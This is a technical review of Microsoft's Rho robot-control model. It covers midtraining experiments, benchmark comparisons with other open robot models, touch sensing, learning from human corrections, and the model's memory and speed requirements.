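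Midtraining uses far more demonstrations than it saves on a handful of tasks. In the 25% case, it saved about 690 demonstrations over five tasks, or roughly 140 per task. At that rate, a developer would need about 170 new tasks to save the 23,000 demonstrations that midtraining used. The stage makes sense when the resulting model is used for many tasks or by many people. Anyone who downloads one of Microsoft's three midtrained versions gets the saving without collecting the midtraining data.

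The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from learning about the robot, because midtraining familiarised the model with RoboTwin's cameras, graphics and simulated physics as well. Midtraining a second model on one of the four other robots that RoboTwin supports would have helped to separate the two effects. The robot was also not entirely new to Rho-base, because the UR AI Trainer in the pretraining mixture has the same kind of arms.

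A test on a physical FR3 Duo avoids the problem of simulated graphics. The robot had to remove a plug from one power strip and insert it into another while holding a strip steady. Bagaria and colleagues finetuned three models on the same demonstrations for 50,000 steps each. The model without midtraining succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, the one midtrained for one pass (epoch) through the FR3 Duo data in 23, and the one midtrained for two passes in 26.

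If midtraining had no effect, a gap as large as that between 18 and 26 would arise by chance about one time in 25. Either of the smaller steps could easily be due to chance, so the test supports midtraining but provides little evidence about the value of the second pass. Much of the improvement came when the plug started in an unusual position near the edge of what the demonstrations covered. The team's explanation is that midtraining teaches the model which parts of the workspace the arms can reach and how they get there. This is plausible, because 150 demonstrations of one task show only a small part of the robot's range.

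The developers of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 had already followed pretraining with training that concentrated on their target robots, but they treated it as the last step and hoped the model would then manage new tasks without more demonstrations. Bagaria and colleagues assume that users will have to finetune, and they judge midtraining by how much easier it makes finetuning.

In a Toyota study, Lin, Arora and colleagues came closest to the same training recipe and tested its parts more thoroughly. They trained 89 models with five kinds of additional data, used at different stages, and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 physical ones. Recordings from other robots helped most when used only in the first stage, before training on the target robot. Questions about images helped in both stages, especially with unfamiliar tasks and instructions about unfamiliar objects. Rho was also trained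 on data from many robots first and then from one, with questions about images in both stages. The study therefore independently supports the recipe, including its benefit for following language instructions, which the Rho team did not measure.

The 89-model study does not show how much the robot-specific stage helps, because all the models trained on data from the target robot. The RoboTwin and plug experiments measure this by comparing models with and without the stage. The RoboTwin comparison covers four amounts of task data, whereas Lin, Arora and colleagues finetuned with only one, 200 demonstrations per task.

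The two studies' results seem to conflict for tasks the models had already been trained on. Lin, Arora and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit from additional data on such tasks, while Rho did better on RoboEval when its pretraining included questions. But Rho's advantage shrank as finetuning continued, and might have disappeared with enough of it.

The Toyota team also found a large benefit on new tasks with limited practice. Its best model completed an average of 90% of the steps in three long tasks, such as packing a bag and putting away dishes, after finetuning on 200 demonstrations of each. A model pretrained only on the target robot's data did worse, mostly because it lacked precision. It often failed to fit a cap onto a bottle or grasp a transparent cup, while the best model did both consistently.

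## How the September model performed against other open models

Bagaria and colleagues compared Rho with three other open-weights robot models, both on physical robots and in simulation. Rho had the highest overall score in every comparison except one, where it tied for first. Its largest leads were on two of the physical robots. Microsoft had already midtrained Rho on hundreds of hours of data from both, while the two rivals in those tests had no such training.

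### The rivals and the procedure

π0.5 is Physical Intelligence's successor to π0. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma backbone for it and an action expert of 300 million parameters. The same analysis gives GR00T N1.7 a smaller backbone, of 2 billion parameters, and a larger action expert, of 1 billion. Nvidia built that model mainly for humanoid robots. Nvidia pretrained it on about 32,000 hours of robot demonstrations and first-person video of people, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation.

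MolmoAct2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and several partners. The team took a VLM with about 4 billion parameters, trained it further on spatial questions and attached a 36-block action expert (Fang, Duan and colleagues, *MolmoAct2*, 2026). They released their training data and code as well as the weights.

Rho has 5.22 billion parameters in total, more than 1.5 times as many as π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. Any win over those two models is therefore a win by a larger model, even though Rho uses only the first 14 of its backbone's 32 language blocks to control a robot.

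For the physical tests, the team used parallel A/B evaluation. An operator arranges the objects and runs each model once, restoring the same arrangement between runs, then moves on to a new arrangement. So no model gets easier starting positions than another, and gradual changes in the laboratory affect all of them about equally.

An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every stage and the result was still in place when time ran out. A plug that went in and then fell out counted as a failure, as did a safety stop or an object dropped out of reach. Nobody could help the robot during an attempt. The operator repeated an attempt only if an unrelated fault, such as a lost camera signal, spoiled it before the model did anything meaningful.

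Bagaria and colleagues don't mention hiding from the operator which model was running. The operator resets the scene by hand and decides when a movement is dangerous enough to stop, so the operator's expectations could have affected a few results. Kolobov, who led the project, ran the final BusyBox trials himself.

### Results on three physical robots

| Test | Robot | Demonstrations for finetuning | Attempts per model | Rho | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
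|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BusyBox | YAM Box | About 2,000 | 60 | 90% | 90% | Below 90% |
| Toolbox packing | UR AI Trainer | About 150 | 30 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Small-electronics cleanup | UR AI Trainer | About 160 | 30 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| Five task variants, average | FR3 Duo | About 100 to 300 per dataset | 150 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 50.0% |

BusyBox was the only test with plentiful demonstrations. An experienced operator can complete each of its tasks by remote control in less than 15 seconds, so 2,000 recordings cover them well. Rho and π0.5 each succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts. With so few attempts, either model's true success rate could be about ten percentage points higher than the other's.

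This was also the only physical test that included MolmoAct2, which Fang and colleagues had trained on 720 hours of demonstrations from a similar pair of YAM arms. Rho scored higher than MolmoAct2, although its midtraining on the YAM Box used only about 290 hours. π0.5 had also learned from related two-armed robots. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that Rho is comparable to the best open models when demonstrations are plentiful, which is fair given the tie.

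Microsoft did not report results on a fully rearranged BusyBox, where π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 had done badly in the earlier study. The September test varied the control settings and the position of the whole box, but its description mentions no rearranged modules. Rho's 90% score therefore shows that it can learn the tasks, but not whether it can do them on a box that looks new.

On the UR AI Trainer, the tasks were longer and had fewer demonstrations. One of them, toolbox packing, resembles a task in the January videos. The robot has to lift a tray of tools with both arms, fit it into a toolbox without spilling anything, close the lid and fasten the latch. The lid won't close if the tray is slightly out of line. Rho succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, π0.5 in six and GR00T N1.7 in five.

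In the electronics task, the robot picks up two components, each about 4 centimetres long, and puts them into the two empty compartments of a tray. The components have little to grip, and the compartments are small. Rho finished the job in 18 attempts and π0.5 in 12.

The two models were closer in skill than those numbers suggest. Each attempt had four stages, two pickups and two placements. Rho's published progress score of 82.5% means it completed 99 of 120 stages, and π0.5's score of 80.8% means it completed 97. Rho more often failed to pick up a component and so missed the following placement too, which concentrated its missed stages in fewer attempts. π0.5 tended to fail at the final placement, so the attempt failed even though the earlier stages had gone well.

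Rho's lead was clearest on the FR3 Duo. The team finetuned each model on three sets of demonstrations and tested five task variants:

- moving a plug from one power strip to another
- stacking tumblers
- unstacking them
- corking a test tube and putting it in a rack
- taking the tube out and uncorking it

Rho succeeded in 120 of 150 attempts, GR00T N1.7 in 75 and π0.5 in 70. Stacking was harder than unstacking for all three models, and racking was harder than unracking, because putting things together requires more precise alignment than taking them apart.

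Rho's advantage was largest on the harder direction of each pair. It stacked the tumblers in 70.0% of attempts, 33.3 percentage points more than the better of the two other models, and racked the test tube in 63.3%, a lead of 30.0 points. Many of its failures came late in the attempt. In tumbler stacking, it completed 85.8% of the stages, so it had usually picked up at least one tumbler before failing.

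### How much thirty attempts can show

A success rate from 30 attempts is a rough estimate. For Rho's 14 successes in toolbox packing, the 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 30% to 64%. For π0.5's six successes, it runs from about 10% to 37%, so the two ranges overlap slightly. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. On the electronics task, a gap as large as the one between 18 and 12 successes would arise by chance about 20% of the time.

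The two tasks together are more convincing than either alone, because Rho led on both. Chance would produce a combined lead over π0.5 this large less than 2% of the time. On the FR3 Duo, chance is not a plausible explanation for Rho's lead over GR00T N1.7. The interval for Rho's success rate over all 150 attempts is about 73% to 86%, compared with about 42% to 58% for GR00T N1.7.

Every model was tested on the same arrangements, so counting how often one succeeded where another failed would have been more informative than comparing totals. Those counts could have reduced the uncertainty further, but the team published only the totals.

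None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs. The developers appear to have finetuned each model once per task or dataset, and a second run on the same demonstrations might have produced a somewhat better or worse model. Testing the same trained model more times would not show how much results vary between runs.

### What the physical tests compare

On the UR AI Trainer and the FR3 Duo, Rho started finetuning from a version midtrained on the same robot, while π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 started from their general pretrained versions. The results therefore compare Microsoft's whole recipe with two models that lacked that midtraining, and they can't show whether Phi-Phy is a better backbone than PaliGemma or Cosmos-Reason2.

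The plug task gives some idea of how much midtraining contributed. In the midtraining experiment, Rho succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts with midtraining and 18 of 30 without it. Bagaria and colleagues put Rho's lead over the better rival on this task at 20 percentage points. If that comparison used the same 26 successes, as seems likely, the rival succeeded about 20 times, or roughly 67%, slightly ahead of Rho's 60% without midtraining. A difference of two attempts is too small to mean anything by itself, but the comparison suggests that Rho owed its lead on this task to midtraining.

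The team published no such results for the other physical tasks. To complete the comparison, they would have had to midtrain π0.5 on the same FR3 Duo recordings and then finetune it. Some of those recordings are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily do this.

Midtraining may also have trained Rho on tasks close to the test tasks. The midtraining recordings from the UR AI Trainer included packing tools and electronics, and those from the FR3 Duo included plugging cables into computers. Bagaria and colleagues kept the test tasks out of midtraining in their RoboTwin simulation, but they don't say whether they did the same for the physical robots. If similar toolboxes or trays appeared in the recordings, part of Rho's lead came from earlier training on the task.

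The comparison is fair in practice for someone who owns one of these robots. They can download the midtrained version of Rho for free and, with 150 demonstrations, will probably get better results from it than from either rival. Owners of other robots have to start from Rho-base, so the simulated tests are a better guide for them.

### RoboEval

The team used Rho-base on RoboEval, so no model had an extra stage of training on one robot. They finetuned all four models on the same demonstrations for 40,000 steps and gave each 300 attempts per task.

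| Task | Rho | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a tray | 99% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Pick up a book | 85% | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| Hand over a cube | 80% | 79% | 86% | 64% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 77% | 61% | 42% | 37% |
| Lift a pot | 71% | 72% | 57% | 67% |
| Rotate valves | 69% | 57% | 60% | 59% |
| Stack two blocks | 55% | 43% | 47% | 56% |
| Close a box | 50% | 53% | 28% | 44% |
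| **Average** | **73%** | **67%** | **61%** | **61%** |

Rho averaged 73.4%, which was 6.3 points higher than π0.5. With 2,400 attempts per model, luck in the test itself can't explain a gap that large. The lead came from four tasks: the two with books, the one with valves and the one with blocks. On the other four, the two models were within three points of each other.

Bagaria and colleagues report that Rho was best on three tasks and matched the best rival on the other five. Calling the cube task a match is generous, since MolmoAct2 was about six points ahead.

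The team also measured how the robots moved. Rho's grippers travelled 1.41 metres per attempt on average, compared with 1.45 for π0.5 and 1.66 for GR00T N1.7. A shorter average path can suggest more efficient movement, but it may also reflect a higher success rate, because a simulated attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds. MolmoAct2 dropped or lost its grip on objects least often, and its arms hit each other about half as often as Rho's.

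The training setup may have favoured Rho. For each recorded action chunk in a training step, Rho and MolmoAct2 were trained on eight different sets of random noise, while π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 used one, in line with their own methods. The extra training can't fully explain Rho's result, since MolmoAct2 had it too and scored 61%.

The other, more serious feature is that the Rho team had used RoboEval to choose the action expert's shape and learning rate. The versions they tried scored between about 62% and 67%, a spread nearly as large as Rho's final lead. Choosing the best is normal engineering, but it fitted Rho to this test. The team finetuned the rivals on RoboEval's demonstrations but did not redesign them for the test.

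Earlier experiments with Rho suggest the same. Rho reached 61.0% on RoboEval without robot pretraining, and MolmoAct2 and GR00T N1.7 did no better after pretraining on large collections of robot data. Phi-Phy may be an unusually good starting point for robot control, or the design and settings the team chose may suit RoboEval especially well. Replacing Phi-Phy with PaliGemma and repeating the test would help separate these explanations, but the team published no such experiment.

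Rankings also depend on who does the testing. Fang and colleagues report that MolmoAct2 beat π0.5 on RoboEval, whereas the Rho team found π0.5 six points ahead of MolmoAct2. Each team's own model finished first in its test. The teams may have used different task settings or amounts of finetuning, and each had the most experience with its own model. A six-point lead in a developer's own test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would rank elsewhere.

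### LIBERO and its two scores

Rho averaged 97.9% over LIBERO's four groups of tasks, ahead of MolmoAct2 at 97.2%, π0.5 at 96.9% and GR00T N1.7 at 96.5%. Rho's lead comes entirely from the group with the longest tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove, where Rho scored 95.9% and the next best model scored 93.2%. In each of the other three groups, at least one rival scored slightly higher than Rho.

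The four models were not tested under the same conditions. The Rho team copied the other models' scores from their developers' reports and acknowledges that the procedures may differ. Rho also received training beyond finetuning on demonstrations. After finetuning, the team ran it in the simulator while a scripted expert corrected its mistakes, and trained a small added module on the corrections.

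But Bagaria and colleagues report a higher score, 98.3%, in their discussion of the action expert. They describe it as the result for the finished Rho-base after 40,000 steps of finetuning and don't mention any corrections there. The corrections appear to have made the model slightly worse.

They don't explain the discrepancy. The scores may come from separate finetuning runs, or from separate tests of one model. If both rest on 6,000 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.4 points about one time in ten. The 98.3% could also be a mistake, because it is exactly Rho's score in the spatial relations group, one of the four groups.

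Rho would probably have ranked first on LIBERO even without corrections. A version with no corrections and much less pretraining had already reached 97.8%, above every rival's published score. Corrections appear to have added very little on this benchmark, where there was hardly any room for improvement.

First place on LIBERO means little because many open models report strong results on it. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a study of how fast robot models run, covers 18 such models from 2025 and 2026.

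A model that has learned the 40 scenes may also score well despite understanding instructions poorly, since it may be able to guess the task from the picture. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines this in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 by replacing a noun in the instruction, or the whole instruction with a random sentence, while keeping everything else the same. The experiment did not include Rho.

### Newer models and outside tests

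No independent group appears to have published a test of Rho by early December 2026. Its developers claim only that Rho was the strongest of the models they compared, under the training budgets and procedures they used.

Newer models than those were available. Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in April 2025 and π0.7 a year later. Bagaria and colleagues cite π0.7 but did not test it, and they compared their model only with others that have open weights. They also left out world-action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do.

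Other models had overtaken π0.5 by June 2026, when it was 15th in a ranking hosted by Nvidia, with success rates of 22% to 34% across three sets of trials. GR00T N1.6, the version before the one Microsoft tested, was 19th, with 3% to 10%. Nvidia says the order closely matches results from RoboArena, a benchmark on physical robots. The models above π0.5 were not necessarily open, and the ranking's tasks differ from Microsoft's. Even so, outperforming π0.5 in September did not necessarily mean outperforming the best model available.

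Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would have been a stronger competitor. Xiaomi reports a 57.6% success rate on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark where the previous best was 46.6%, and an average score of 20.07 on another benchmark, RoboDojo, up from 13.07. The company released the model openly on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). That was weeks before the Rho report, probably too late for a new round of physical trials. Microsoft has published no Rho scores on either benchmark, so the two models can't be compared on a common test.

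## Touch and learning from corrections: January's promises and September's model

Microsoft called Rho-alpha a "VLA+" because it used touch sensors and because the company wanted it to learn from people's corrections. Rho, the September model, does not use touch sensing, but it can learn from corrections, and Bagaria and colleagues measured how much this helps on a physical robot.

### Why Rho does not use touch

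In January, Microsoft filmed robot arms with touch sensors inserting a plug and packing a toolbox. But Rho receives only camera images, the instruction and the arms' positions.

Bagaria and colleagues list touch as future work. They explain that touch sensors are not standardised, have technical shortcomings and are rare on working robots, so researchers have collected little data with them. These are good reasons for a general robot model to leave touch out, but they applied equally in January. Microsoft may have left touch out because it decided to release Rho openly, and a model that expects touch readings is of little use to a laboratory whose grippers have no touch sensors.

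The shortage of touch data is easing. *FTP-1* (2026), which Bagaria and colleagues cite, describes about 3,000 hours of touch recordings, roughly ten times what the Rho team had for midtraining on any one robot. The recordings come from 26 sources and 21 different sensors. Some sensors produce images and others grids of readings, so a model trained on data from one sensor may be unable to use data from another.

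### When the socket is out of sight

As a robot pushes a plug towards a socket, the gripper and the plug can hide the opening from the cameras. By then the plug may be misaligned by only a millimetre or two. If one of Rho's 256-pixel-wide pictures covers 50 centimetres of table, each pixel covers about 2 millimetres, so the misalignment may not show up. A wrist camera is closer, but the plug often blocks its view.

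The arm's position also shows when something is blocking the gripper, because the gripper stops short of its target. But the plug may stop at the same depth whether it has hit the left or right edge of the opening, and the robot has to move in opposite directions to fix the two errors. A touch sensor can distinguish them because the contact pushes the plug against the fingertips in different directions.

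*VecTile* (2026) describes a fingertip sensor that measures force in three directions and costs less than $4 in materials per sensing surface. In a typical successful plug insertion, the sideways force on the fingertips fell as the aligned plug entered the socket. A robot could use such a drop as a sign to keep pushing.

*GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision–Tactile–Language–Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot inserting a tube into a hole succeeded 99% of the time with touch and 31% with only camera images and the arm's position. GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controlled the robot. In one example without touch, the robot kept trying at nearly the same angle and had not finished after 300 steps. With touch, it tried different directions and finished at step 191.

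### How much touch helped other VLAs

Morissette, Abyaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Modality Fusion for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested adding touch to an existing VLA, the faster version of OpenVLA that produces continuous commands. They fitted the gripper with DIGIT, a sensor whose small camera films a soft gel pad as it deforms against an object. They collected 80 demonstrations per task and used them to train one version of the model without touch and others that added it in different ways.

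One common method adds touch readings to the sequence of images and words that the language model processes. Morissette and colleagues instead proposed using the readings to scale and shift the numbers inside the image encoder, which keeps the sequence the same length.

| Task | Cameras only | Touch added to the sequence | Touch used to adjust the image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a round peg, 2 mm clearance | 20 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
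| Plugging in a USB cable | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Opening a drawer | 10 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Plugging in an HDMI cable (not in training) | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The robot also pushed less hard with the new method. Its average peak force with the USB cable was 10 newtons, down from 15 with cameras only. Every insertion attempt began with the plug or peg already in the gripper, so the results do not cover picking the object up.

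Touch can also make a model worse at picking things up. In *AT-VLA* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues finetuned a VLA called GO-1 to unzip a bag, stamp a page, wipe a vase and unscrew a lid. Without touch data, GO-1 succeeded 22% of the time on average. When the team fed force readings into the model's action expert throughout each task, success fell to 13%. Most of the failures came during grasping, before the robot had touched anything, because the extra input drew the model's attention away from the object it was supposed to pick up. Feeding in the touch sensor's images instead reduced success to 2%.

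Li and colleagues solved this by adding a small network that lets touch readings through only when the gripper is in contact with something. Success rose to 39%, and to 50% when the action expert also processed new touch readings three times for each run of the slower vision-language model. The paper gives two scores for the original GO-1 on the stamping task, 33% and 13%. With the lower score, GO-1's average would be about 17%, so the simple method would appear less harmful and the final one more beneficial.

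Rho-alpha's touch readings also went directly to its action expert, according to TechTalks. The GO-1 results show that touch readings can still harm a model when they take this route. Rho-alpha may have avoided the problem because Microsoft included touch in its main training, whereas GO-1 first received touch readings during finetuning. Microsoft published no comparison of Rho-alpha with and without touch, so it is unknown whether touch improved the model.

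*TAP-VLA* (2026) supports the conclusion that how touch is added matters. Across four tasks, the paper's own method succeeded in 94 of 120 attempts, while two other ways of adding touch did about as well overall as π0.5 without touch. On the plug and gear tasks, π0.5 often got the part roughly into place and then jammed it.

Rho usually managed to move a power plug without touch sensing, so it does not need touch for every insertion. Touch would probably help more with putting test tubes into a rack, where Rho failed more often.

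### Turning a correction into a starting point

A robot trained on demonstrations has mostly learned from situations that skilled operators get into. A small mistake can put it in a situation that no operator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Corrections provide examples from these situations.

The usual way to learn from corrections is to finetune the model, which takes a lot of computing power and can damage its other skills. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that leaves the model unchanged. Seven of the paper's ten authors also worked on Rho.

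Once Rho's action expert has drawn its random starting numbers, it adds no further randomness. For a given observation *o* (the pictures, the instruction and the position of the arms), the starting numbers *z* therefore determine the whole movement *a*. If *G* stands for the expert's ten steps, then *a* = *G*(*o*, *z*). FlowDAgger replaces the random numbers with the output of a small network, π:

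*a* = *G*(*o*, π(*o*))

The small network learns which starting numbers to supply as follows:

1. The robot works on its own until a person sees it going wrong and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a type of 3D mouse.
2. A computer collects the commands the robot executed into a corrected action chunk, *a*\*. The chunk can contain some of the model's own commands as well as the person's.
3. The computer runs this chunk backwards through the action expert to find starting numbers that would have produced it: *z*\* ≈ *G*⁻¹(*o*, *a*\*).
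4. As a check, it runs the action expert forwards from *z*\*. If the result differs too much from *a*\*, it discards the example.
5. It trains the small network to produce *z*\* from *o*, by reducing the average of ‖π(*o*) − *z*\*‖².

Running the action expert backwards is harder than running it forwards. A forward step subtracts a tenth of the estimated velocity *v*, so a backward step has to add it back:

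*x*ₜ = *x*ₜ₋₀.₁ + 0.1 × *v*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *o*)

The number the computer has to find, *x*ₜ, is also on the right-hand side, so the computer guesses a value, puts it into the right-hand side and uses the result as a better guess.

Suppose the velocity at one step equals *x*ₜ. A forward step from 1.0 then leads to 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. To go back, the computer can start with 0.9 as its guess. The formula gives 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, then 0.9 + 0.099 = 0.999, then 0.9999. A few repetitions almost recover the original 1.0.

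The errors from stopping at 0.99 add up over ten steps. Murray and colleagues tested both options with π0.5 on a simulated assembly task. With a single calculation per step, the average squared error in the reconstructed movement was about 20 times as large as with five repetitions. Training on the inaccurate examples lowered the success rate from the original model's 64% to 59%, while training on the accurate ones raised it to 87%.

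Rho's version of the small network has three layers and reuses the features the backbone extracts from images and text. Its published dimensions imply roughly 5 to 6 million parameters, about a thousandth of Rho's total. The rest of Rho stays frozen.

### What the corrections achieved

Bagaria and colleagues first tried FlowDAgger on six tasks from Meta-World, the simulated test that Microsoft had used for PLEX. They gave Rho only limited training on Meta-World so that it would have room to improve. A program with access to the exact position of every object then supplied the corrections, taking over at a random point in each episode.

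The researchers ran the physical test on an FR3 Duo robot, using versions of Rho finetuned on 150 demonstrations per task. They chose ten difficult starting positions for each task, with objects at the edge of the workspace or turned at unusual angles. A person supervised 15 further episodes.

| Task | Corrected episodes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: assembly | 50 | 45% | 78% |
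| Meta-World: pulling with a stick | 50 | 58% | 78% |
| Meta-World: picking an object out of a hole | 50 | 22% | 37% |
| Meta-World: inserting an object by hand | 50 | 73% | 86% |
| Meta-World: hammering | 50 | 92% | 100% |
| Meta-World: basketball | 50 | 55% | 61% |
| **Meta-World average** | | **57.5%** | **73.3%** |
| FR3 Duo: test-tube assembly | 15 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| FR3 Duo: plug insertion | 15 | 20 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

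Each Meta-World score comes from 100 attempts, so chance could explain the gain on basketball but not the average gain. The physical results are impressive given that the extra data had only a tenth as many episodes as the original demonstrations.

The results are also narrower than they look, because the person gave corrections on the same ten starting positions that the team used in the test. The robot tried each position three times, and attempts from the same position are likely to go similarly, so the 30 attempts provide less evidence than attempts from 30 different positions would. The test shows that a user who knows where a robot fails can fix those failures quickly. Bagaria and colleagues did not report whether the robot also improved at other difficult positions or got worse at ordinary ones.

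They also did not try adding 15 ordinary demonstrations from the same ten positions, which might have helped as well. Murray and colleagues made a similar comparison with π0.5 on eight physical tasks. With 5 to 20 extra episodes per task, FlowDAgger did better than finetuning the whole model on six tasks, equally well on one and slightly worse on the other.

The largest gain from corrections was in toolbox packing on two UR5e arms, where ten corrected episodes raised π0.5's success rate from 13% to 80%, compared with 63% for finetuning. In the September comparison on a similar task, Rho led π0.5 by 27 percentage points, much less than the 67 points π0.5 gained from corrections. The tests may have used different starting positions, but for someone who needs one task to work, a few corrections may matter more than the choice between these two models.

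### What the robot keeps and what it cannot learn

Murray and colleagues also checked whether learning one task made the model worse at others. They taught π0.5 to use a hammer in Meta-World, then tested it on five tasks that it had originally completed 96% of the time. After full finetuning on 50 demonstrations, its average success rate on those tasks fell to 2%. With FlowDAgger, it fell only to 88%, and the model also learned to hammer slightly better.

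FlowDAgger still reduced success on a pushing task from 96% to 56%, because the small network supplies the starting numbers for every task, including those it has not practised. The original model has not changed, so a user can undo this by switching the small network off and going back to random starting numbers.

Leaving the model frozen also limits what it can learn. The small network can only choose among movements the action expert can produce. In Rho, the small network's outputs must also stay between −3 and 3, which keeps it from supplying extreme starting numbers. If the expert has never learned anything like twisting a plug while pushing it, a person's demonstration of that movement may have no usable starting point. Murray and colleagues say a user may then need more data or a method that changes the model itself.

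Corrections cannot replace touch either, because the small network receives no information that Rho does not already have. If a plug caught on the left edge of a socket looks the same as one caught on the right, the network has to supply the same starting numbers for both, even if a person corrected the robot in opposite directions.

### Updating the whole model instead

Physical Intelligence took the opposite approach with π∗0.6, a successor to π0.5, by updating all the model's parameters. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained it on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones.

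To learn from failures, the model needs labels that separate good movements from bad ones. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If a movement brings the robot closer to success than this network predicted, by a large enough margin, it gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The main model trains on all the movements with their labels, and when the robot is working, the model's instructions include the positive label.

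On long tasks, this approach more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks and folded garments per hour compared with training on demonstrations alone, and it cut failures by about half. Amin and colleagues ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

π∗0.6's method needed far more practice. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 600 independent attempts and 360 attempts with corrections in each of two rounds, while Rho's physical test used 15 corrected episodes per task. These amounts are not directly comparable, because the espresso, laundry and box tasks are much longer and Amin's team wanted speed as well as success. They argue that corrections alone are unlikely to achieve both, since interrupting a robot is disruptive and people cannot easily correct small inefficiencies. FlowDAgger seems better suited to fixing a known weakness with little data,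 and π∗0.6's method to making a robot faster and more reliable at a whole job. Neither team compared the two methods on the same tasks.

Both methods alternate between collecting experience and training. On the FR3 Duo, Bagaria and colleagues trained the small network separately from the test and kept it fixed during every scored attempt. Rho's cycle is short and changes few parameters, but it is still the kind of retraining that, in June, Microsoft claimed Rho-alpha could do without.

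## What a small backbone gains and costs a robot

Microsoft argues for a small backbone because of its speed. A robot has to interpret new images while its arms are moving, and the same computer has to generate the movements. But Bagaria and colleagues did not publish how fast Rho runs or what hardware it needs. Its dimensions allow an estimate, and measurements of a similar model, π0.5, give some idea of how fast it needs to be.

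### The memory and computation Rho needs

Rho has 5.22 billion parameters and runs in bfloat16, a format that stores each number in two bytes, so its weights take up about 10.4 gigabytes. They fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but not on the smallest computers used on robots, which have 8 gigabytes.

The robot doesn't need all of those weights to move. The action expert takes its information after block 14 of the decoder, so the 18 blocks above it and the table that turns the backbone's output into words don't affect the robot's movements. Without them, about 2.9 billion parameters remain, or 5.8 gigabytes. Bagaria and colleagues don't say whether their software skips the upper blocks or runs them and ignores the result. Nvidia and the SmolVLA team dropped the unused layers of their backbones, but Microsoft needed the upper blocks in training because Phi-Phy has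 to produce words to answer questions about images.

The amount of computation follows from the same numbers. For every position in the sequence, each parameter in a matrix costs roughly one multiplication and one addition. Three camera pictures make 768 patches, and each patch passes through about 2.0 billion parameters in the image encoder, the projector and the first 14 blocks:

2 × 2.0 billion × 768 ≈ 3.1 trillion operations

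The words of the instruction add a little more. The action expert has 542 million parameters and processes only 51 positions, one for the arms and 50 for the commands, but it runs ten times.

| Part | Parameters used | Operations per query |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-Phy up to block 14 | 2.0 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| All of Phi-Phy | 4.1 billion | 6.2 trillion |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, for comparison | About 14 billion | About 22 trillion |
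| Action expert, ten passes | 0.54 billion | About 0.6 trillion |

Distilling the 15-billion-parameter model and stopping at block 14 together cut the backbone's work by a factor of about seven. The backbone still does most of the computation, so Microsoft was right to look for savings there.

π0.5 has a backbone of 3 billion parameters and uses all its layers. If Rho's software skips the upper blocks, a query to Rho should take about as much computation as a query to π0.5.

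Finetuning needs far more memory than running the model. Training with AdamW, the method Microsoft used, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trainable parameter, and Rho has about 4.91 billion of them. At two bytes per number, the weights, gradients and averages take up about 40 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate results of each step. Bagaria and colleagues used four Nvidia B200 chips to finetune Rho for a task on the FR3 Duo. Demonstrations cannot change the blocks above 14, because the error from the action expert never reaches them, so removing those blocks would roughly halve the memory needed. Even then, finetuning would barely fit on a 24-gigabyte card, whereas SmolVLA's developers designed their model to be trained on one.

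### How fast is fast enough

The best measurements come from another Microsoft project. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on several computers to find out where a robot's model should run. Kolobov, who led the Rho project, is a coauthor. The team finetuned π0.5 to control two SO-101 arms, which cost about $300 each. The robot had 70 seconds to pick up a roll of tape, hand it from one arm to the other and put it in a box. The model predicted 50 commands at a time and the robot executed 20 of them. The team used real-time chunking to hide some of the delay.

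| Computer | Time to produce a chunk | Success rate | Average length of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, a data-centre chip | About 60 ms | 80% | About 34 s |
| Jetson Thor, a large onboard computer | About 144 ms | 80% | About 34 s |
| Jetson Orin AGX, a smaller onboard computer | About 440 ms | 30% | About 42 s |

The robot succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts (80%) on one computer and six of 20 (30%) on the other, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. On the Orin, it ran out of commands before the next chunk was ready, so it moved in jerks. Most of its failures happened while it was picking up the tape or handing it over, when an error of a few centimetres was enough to make it drop the tape.

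The A100 was more than twice as fast as the Thor, but the robot succeeded no more often with it. Twenty attempts could easily be too few to show a small difference, and a task with moving objects might have shown a larger one. Still, the result suggests that speed matters a great deal up to a point and much less beyond it. A backbone has to be small enough to reach that speed on the available hardware, but shrinking it further may gain nothing.

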